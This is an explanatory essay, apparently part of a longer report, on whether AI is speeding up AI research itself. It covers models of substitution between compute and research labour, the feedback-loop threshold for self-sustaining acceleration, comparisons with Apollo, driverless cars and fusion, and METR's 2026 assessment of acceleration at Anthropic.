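This explains how Claude can write most of Anthropic's code without doubling the speed of progress. Staff estimated a fourfold increase in their own output, but for research as a whole to speed up that much, AI would have to make more than 80% of the work ten times faster. Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, because engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. Better coding also doesn't shorten a training run, which can take three months or more.

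The share of the work that AI can do is not fixed, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology: the same chips supply more AI labour, and fewer tasks remain that only people can do. In the example, increasing AI's coding speed from ten to a hundred times that of people raises the speed of research from 1.6 to 1.7 times. Extending the tenfold gain to 80% of the work raises it to 3.6 times. Models that learned to judge which experiments are worth running would therefore add far more than models that only wrote code faster.

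### Can AI labour replace computing power?

Even a company with unlimited AI researchers would have to test their ideas, and tests use computing power. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Labour and computing power are substitutes if careful thought lets researchers run fewer or smaller experiments, and complements if every promising idea eventually needs a large test.

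Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research effort with a standard formula:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

- F is research effort.
- K is computing power for experiments.
- L is research labour, whether from people or AI.
- γ (gamma) is the weight of computing power.
- σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily one input replaces the other. Above 1 they are substitutes, and below 1 they are complements.

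The next table shows how research effort changes if AI multiplies labour while computing power stays the same. It gives the two inputs equal weight, for illustration.

| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 0 | No gain | No gain |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A large increase in computing power per employee would suggest that companies can easily substitute computing for labor. They estimated σ = 2.58 from 27 data points, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. At that value, if wages double relative to the price of computing, companies use about six times as much computing power per employee.

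But experiments may have to grow with the models. If a company triples both its research computing and the size of its training runs, it can run no more experiments near full size than before. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

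The data are not good enough to show which version is right. Companies do not publish how they divide their computing power, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that research always used a third as much as training. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of experiments never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs under study. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 used nine times as much computing power as its final training runs, rather than a third as much. Until better data exist, nobody can say whether METR's early forecast is more plausible than the delays that Whitfill, Snodin and Becker predict.

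AI models that do research also need chips to run on, and those chips are then unavailable for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, though it did not give the starting share.

### How strong is the feedback loop?

Better models help researchers find better methods, which produce still better models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, this loop would keep speeding up progress without any more people or chips if the product of three quantities exceeded 1.

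- **Return to research:** how much methods improve for a given increase in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both roughly triple each year, which gives a value of 1.
- **Gain in capability:** how far better methods raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They put this at 6.5, which means that tripling the efficiency of methods adds about 7 points.
- **Gain in research effort:** how much each ECI point adds to the research effort. This is the least certain of the three.

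With these values, the third quantity, the increase in research effort per ECI point, has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. At that rate, seven points would almost triple the research effort, which would triple the efficiency of methods again.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no firm evidence that AI made engineers faster. If engineers now work four times as fast, their speed has grown by a factor of 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9%, per point. That is below the threshold, and it probably overstates the gain in research effort, since the fourfold figure comes from staff estimates and labour is only one part of research.

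Better models can help a given amount of money and talent produce more progress even if the feedback loop stays below the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. At 9% per point, the loop's strength is about 0.56, so each improvement in methods leads to another 0.56 times as large, and so on. Together, these add up to 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the first improvement. If these values stayed constant, methods would eventually improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without AI's help. If engineers work only twice as fast, the factor falls to 1.4.

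Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so an average over two years may understate the gain from the next model. Better models also create a slower loop by earning more revenue, which the company uses to buy more chips. This second loop would help even if labour and computing power were strict complements.

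Chan and colleagues, a group that includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, agree that the gains have not reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it. They also consider what would happen once AI did all AI research, which would depend on r, the returns parameter from the equation for ideas. Estimates of r for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, and with no other bottleneck, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. But Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, and Whitfill, Snodin and Becker cite an estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI, at which progress would gradually slow. The evidence is too limited to show whether r is above or below 1.

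### Research judgement and the generalisation problem

A faster loop might not improve models at the work they do poorly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as making training code more efficient, from broad ones that are useful across the economy. The loop can speed up even if only the narrow ones improve. Models could become superhuman at optimising their own training and still be poor at running a shop. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term.

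Generalisation looks like a hard problem for today's AI researchers. Suppose someone has an idea for making skills learned through RL carry over to tasks outside the training. A model can write the code quickly, but the company then has to train one model with the change and another without it, and compare them on tasks that neither was trained on. Small models are an unreliable guide, as Hu and colleagues' conflicting results showed. If only large runs give a clear answer, computing power will limit this research more than labour does. And if the idea fails, someone has to find a better one, which the agents in the NeurIPS test did badly.

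Developers could try to teach models research judgement with RL, but the value of a research direction may become clear only after months, and no program can score it at the start. AI reviewers might serve as graders. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, which matched the human verdicts, but an outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both papers were bad, so the experiment cannot show whether the agents' reviewer would have accepted a good one.

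Anthropic replies that AI advances mostly by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Big ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's models, come years apart. If generalisation also improves through thousands of small changes to training tasks and methods, models can already do much of the work. Anthropic also suggests that research taste may be one more ability that models lack for a time and then acquire. But it admits that such taste might not come from more computing power and data, in which case progress would need a new idea.

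Narrow progress could also produce that idea by accident. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system trying to raise a benchmark score might discover a method for learning from far fewer examples, which would help with every kind of work. No agent has yet done anything comparable in public.

For now, better models probably help more with coverage than with generalisation. A company that uses AI to build thousands of practice environments can make its models better at more kinds of work without knowing why skills fail to carry over from one kind to another.

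## Has adding money and researchers kept progress going so far?

Adding money and researchers has kept AI progress going so far. Since 2019, AI companies have used up the easy gains from one training method after another and have found more each time. Forecasters who expected a slowdown in 2026 were mostly wrong. But this record is short, some well-funded projects outside AI have missed their target dates by decades, and outsiders cannot tell which of several causes kept AI progressing through 2026.

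### One method after another

Between GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-4 in March 2023, most of the gains came from larger pre-training runs. OpenAI added training on human feedback, which produced ChatGPT in November 2022. In September 2024 it released o1, which combined reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and inference scaling. According to 80,000 Hours, companies scaled each method up 10, 100 or 1,000 times until the returns dwindled, then moved on to another.

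Each method became expensive as its returns diminished, but it still worked. The table compares pairs of models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026.

| Main change | Earlier model | Later model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger pre-training | GPT-4o, November 2024: 129.4 | GPT-4.5, February 2025: 137.6 | 8.3 |
| RL and longer thinking | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024: 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025: 139.7 | 6.6 |
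| RL and longer thinking | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: 134.3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025: 141.8 | 7.5 |

Larger pre-training produced at least as large a gain as RL did. But OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much to send text to GPT-4.5 as to GPT-4o, and its small reasoning model o3-mini, released four weeks before GPT-4.5, scored 141.5.

Progress also sped up, from 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to 14 points a year for the best reasoning models since September 2024. If the older trend had continued, the best model in June 2026 would have scored about 144. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month, and the best models had already passed 144 in March 2025. By this measure, the new methods had put AI about 15 months ahead of the old trend.

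RL may not be the only cause of that. The non-reasoning frontier rose by only 0.3 points in the year after GPT-4, then by 11 points in the year to February 2025, not far below the later pace. These yearly figures are rough because each score has a margin of error of several points, but progress had probably begun to speed up before o1 appeared.

Companies can also sometimes keep progress going by returning to an old method once they can afford more of it. By August 2025, pre-training looked exhausted. GPT-5 probably did not use a much better pre-trained model than its predecessors, which Redwood Research took as a sign that OpenAI expected less from pre-training than from RL. But in spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude models made their biggest jump in two years, probably because of a much larger pre-training run.

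### What four successes can show

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn a run of successes into a probability. If all n attempts so far have succeeded, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Counting pre-training, human feedback, RLVR and inference scaling as four successes gives:

- Chance that the next method works: 5/6, or 83%
- Chance that the next three all work: 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 = 5/8, or 63%

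Even 63% is too high, because people chose these four cases knowing they had worked. A list that started in 1980 would include expert systems, whose market collapsed later that decade. Funding fell, and neural networks did not take over the field until after 2012. Adding that failure lowers the chance that the next method works to 71%, and the chance that the next three all work to 42%. All four successes also came while spending on computing power was growing quickly, so they aren't evidence of what happens when that growth slows.

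The record on researchers is less encouraging. Wiblin says Anthropic's research team has grown from tens of people to thousands, possibly a 100-fold increase, without radically speeding up its research. An AI researcher told him that some work that took a PhD student a year a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code. That is loosely a 365-fold gain in productivity, but it only kept the pace of progress roughly constant over the decade.

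This is what we would expect if ideas in AI get harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found with chips. It suggests that companies needed the extra people to keep up the old pace, although nobody can observe what a smaller Anthropic would have achieved. It gives little reason to think that hiring even more people would speed up progress.

### Apollo, driverless cars and fusion

Money and talent on a similar scale have gone into other technologies, with very different results.

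| Project | Spending | Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo programme | About $25 billion, or over $200 billion in today's money | In 1961, a person on the Moon by the end of the decade | Landing in July 1969 |
| Driverless cars | Roughly $100 billion across the industry by 2022 | In 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would have them within five years | A public service without drivers in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, and later in other cities |
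| ITER, an international fusion reactor in France | About €5 billion planned in 2006, later more than €20 billion | Start of operation in 2016 | Start of research now expected in 2034 |

When President Kennedy set Apollo's goal, scientists already understood the physics of reaching the Moon. Engineers could work on the rocket, the lander and the spacesuits at the same time, and anyone could tell whether they had succeeded. About 400,000 people worked on the programme at its peak. The United States later cut Apollo's funding and ended the programme early, and nobody has walked on the Moon since December 1972.

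Driverless cars are closer to language models because they depend on neural networks and gave impressive demonstrations years before they were reliable. Rare situations on the road caused most of the delay. Money and talent eventually produced a working service, but not for every company that invested. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business of its subsidiary Cruise in 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

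Fusion is the most worrying comparison because it also made steady, measurable progress before it stalled. Researchers track that progress with the triple product, which combines a plasma's density, temperature and ability to hold its heat to show how close a reactor is to producing useful energy. The triple product rose more than a thousandfold between the late 1960s and the late 1990s, then hardly moved for two decades while the next big machine fell behind schedule. In December 2022, ten years after its target date, an American laser laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it. The lasers had still drawn about 100 times more energy from the grid than the pellet released.

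But fusion researchers can reply that they never had enough money. A 1976 US government plan set out several levels of funding. It projected a demonstration power plant around 1990 at the highest level, and said a practical plant might never be built at the lowest. Actual spending later fell below the lowest level. Whether fusion shows that money can't solve some problems therefore depends on whether it counts as well funded.

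The answer depends largely on the choice of comparison and the definition of success. All three projects succeeded for long periods if success means only that each year's machines could do something the previous year's could not, but only Apollo reached a stated goal by a stated date. A fairer test would include every project that spent more than, say, $10 billion, whatever its outcome.

AI has one financial advantage over all three. Companies can earn money from language models at every stage of development, while a driverless car that still needs a person behind the wheel saves no wages, and a fusion reactor that uses more power than it makes leaves none to sell. AI companies can therefore keep paying for research for longer without reaching their final goal.

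### The slowdown that forecasters expected

In the second half of 2025, many people who follow AI closely came to expect slower progress. They had hoped that RL on mathematics and code would carry over to messier work, but reasoning models still could not book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told 80,000 Hours that this failure had ruled out one plausible route to very fast gains. 80,000 Hours estimated that more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models had come from longer thinking, and there weren't enough chips for another increase of that size. Ord's estimate of poor returns on RL also suggested that progress would slow.

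In August 2025, Redwood Research lowered its estimate of the chance that AI will be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. It lowered its estimate for the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%.

Progress on the ECI did not slow. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and the best model in October scored only 150.3, which helps explain the pessimism that autumn. The record then rose to 155.1 in December, 161.7 in April and 162.5 in June. The rate of improvement to June was 15 points a year measured from GPT-5, about the same as the existing trend, or 18 points a year measured from October.

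Programmers' opinions of AI changed more suddenly than its benchmark scores. In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called AI agents "slop". In December he wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", and many programmers had the same experience that month, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Yet that model scored 150.0 on the ECI, no higher than GPT-5 had in August. The index combines about 40 benchmarks, but it evidently missed much of what programmers found useful.

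A small gain in reliability could explain the difference. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs (0.99¹⁰⁰), and one that makes half as many mistakes finishes 61%. Somewhere between those two rates, giving the model the job becomes quicker than doing it yourself, so a gradual improvement feels like a breakthrough to the user.

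### How far to trust the time horizons

METR's time horizons show a clearer acceleration. Wiblin puts the doubling time at seven months up to the middle of 2024 and four months since then, which is shorter than the 170 days Redwood Research had forecast. But these figures depend heavily on which tasks METR uses. When METR (2026) replaced its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimates for single models are also very uncertain. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20.

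By mid-2026 the best models had reached the limit of what the tasks could measure. Wiblin could say only that they often completed tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. GPT-5's revised horizon was about 3.5 hours in August 2025. Doubling every 170 days from there gives about 14 hours by July 2026, and doubling every four months gives about 24 hours. Wiblin's range includes both, so it doesn't show which rate is right. The evidence for the faster rate comes mainly from earlier models, whose limits the tasks could still measure.

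The horizons also exaggerate how much of a job a model could take over. METR's human times came from people who were new to the software they worked on. Wiblin thinks someone who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time, which would turn a 20-hour horizon into a two-hour one. At one doubling every four months, this would delay a given milestone by about 13 months without changing the pace of progress.

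A 50% success rate is an average across tasks that a model completes with differing reliability. Wiblin cites a METR rule of thumb that, for tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the middle third, so a company would still need people for the tasks the model never completes.

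Even with these limits, the forecast of a general slowdown in 2026 was wrong, though its reasoning was partly right. In January, 80,000 Hours argued that if agents were becoming better at working alone, it was because Anthropic had trained them on that kind of work, and that the hoped-for spillover from mathematics had not arrived. Models also remained poor at running shops and cafés. But the forecasters wrongly assumed that progress would slow if RL did not generalise. For at least a year, companies could get around this by training on more of the work they cared about.

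### The Mythos jump and what followed

Claude improved at a steady rate for two years on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Claude Mythos Preview then brought about six months' worth of progress in three months. Wiblin says that if that pace had lasted, AGI would have arrived twice as fast as on the old trend.

Mythos 5 followed Mythos Preview by about two months, and the rate of progress seemed to return to normal over that time, even though Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview heavily in their research. In July, Wiblin preferred a simpler explanation for the jump, the size of the model. Mythos is rumoured to have about five times as many parameters as Anthropic's earlier Opus models. On that view, progress jumps every year or two, when a company can afford its largest pre-training run yet, and continues at the old rate in between. He warned that two data points could not settle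 the matter.

Evidence from inside Anthropic, however, suggests that progress has sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a single jump at Mythos still fits the data for public models, but not once the unreleased models are included.

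Epoch AI's public scores give a rough measure of progress. Anthropic's best model gained about 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, then about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast, until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But the second period ends just after the Mythos jump, so the faster rate could reflect either a single jump or a lasting acceleration.

Part of the gain may be Anthropic catching up with its rivals. Its best model was more than three points behind the leader in autumn 2025 and ahead by June. This would help explain why the estimated acceleration drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimate also ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

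Outsiders cannot fully check the assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers go faster. In a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

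METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of it to help from AI, with other causes probably more important in late 2025. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.7, to the new pace. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.2, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast. This fits Anthropic's statement in September that it had seen no sustained doubling it could attribute to AI. It is far below the estimate from employees using the best internal model, who said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

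On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, a variant of one of the three models. Outside researchers can now test part of the record, although Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had seen an early version that was better at AI research.

### How forecasters did

People who extended existing trends did well over one year. At the start of 2025, a group of forecasters who mostly expected AGI soon predicted how AI would score on a range of benchmarks by the end of the year. According to 80,000 Hours, some of their guesses were too high and others too low, but they were right on average. But they expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow two-and-a-half-fold to $16 billion, and it grew almost fivefold to $30 billion.

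Revenue growth accelerated again in early 2026, to an annualised eightfold. But Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, total revenue grows faster even if neither company's growth rate increases.

Forecasts of AGI moved much more than the capability trends did. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of the first general AI system went from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. By late July 2026, Metaculus' own list of questions showed October 2032. Wiblin also moved his forecast earlier. In January 2026, he thought fully automated AI research would begin to look plausible in 2029 or 2030, and in July he brought that forward by about a year. None of these dates has arrived, so nobody can score the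 forecasts yet, but the swings suggest that forecasters react strongly to a few months of good or bad releases.

*AI 2027* has looked both too fast and too slow. In August 2025, tdko, a commenter on the LessWrong forum, checked its curves against GPT-5. To match the scenario, the best model needed to score 85% on SWE-bench, a coding test, by the end of that month, but it had scored about 75%. One of the scenario's curves reached an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5 managed 25 minutes. By November 2026, Mowshowitz judged that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. These are different measures, so both judgements could be right. When the scenario's writers published it, they expected a superhuman coder to arrive about a year and a half later than in the story.

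Progress in 2026 also surprised experts close to the work. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The more pessimistic forecasts of late 2025 therefore underestimated progress, but one year is a short test, and it came before the expected slowdown in chips and money.

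### What kept progress going?

Developers keep the details of their training private, so at least four explanations fit the results of 2025 and 2026, and each implies a different course for future progress.

| Main cause | Evidence for it | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Better or larger RL | Agents became reliable in late 2025 without visible progress on learning on the job | Slower gains once RL can grow only as fast as total computing power, unless methods keep improving |
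| Larger pre-training | The Mythos jump | Jumps every year or two, as long as companies can afford the next larger model |
| Wider coverage | The largest gains came in coding, which companies made their top priority | Steady gains in work that companies pay to train on, and slow gains elsewhere |
| More inference compute | Models write hundreds or thousands of times more reasoning than several years ago | Gains that stop when an AI's work costs as much as a person's |

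The evidence that inference compute is the main cause of recent gains has weakened during 2026. In January, Wiblin thought it might explain more than half of the previous year's gains. He has since partly withdrawn the claim, because Redwood Research found that on METR's tasks AI still cost about 3% as much as a person, even as the tasks got longer. At 3%, a company could spend about 30 times more on inference per task before the AI cost as much as a person. This would give a one-time boost, probably a modest one on problems where more inference no longer helps.

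Models have also improved when they can't write out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's model under this restriction at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because the model solved nearly all of the tasks. The researchers had earlier forecast that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Longer written reasoning cannot explain the gain, which could come from larger pre-training, better RL or training on similar puzzles.

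The other three causes are harder to separate, because a company that trains a larger model usually also gives it more RL on more kinds of tasks and releases the result as one product. METR's finding rules out faster growth in training compute as the reason Anthropic sped up, but compute growth could still explain much of the underlying pace. Knowing that AI helped wouldn't identify the cause either, because AI can improve pre-training, RL and the supply of training tasks all at once.

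The next few scores may not show which of the four routes is driving progress. Epoch AI's trend predicts that a record-setting model released at the end of 2026 would score about 170, with a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176. A score in that range would show that progress had continued, but a company could reach it by any of the four routes.
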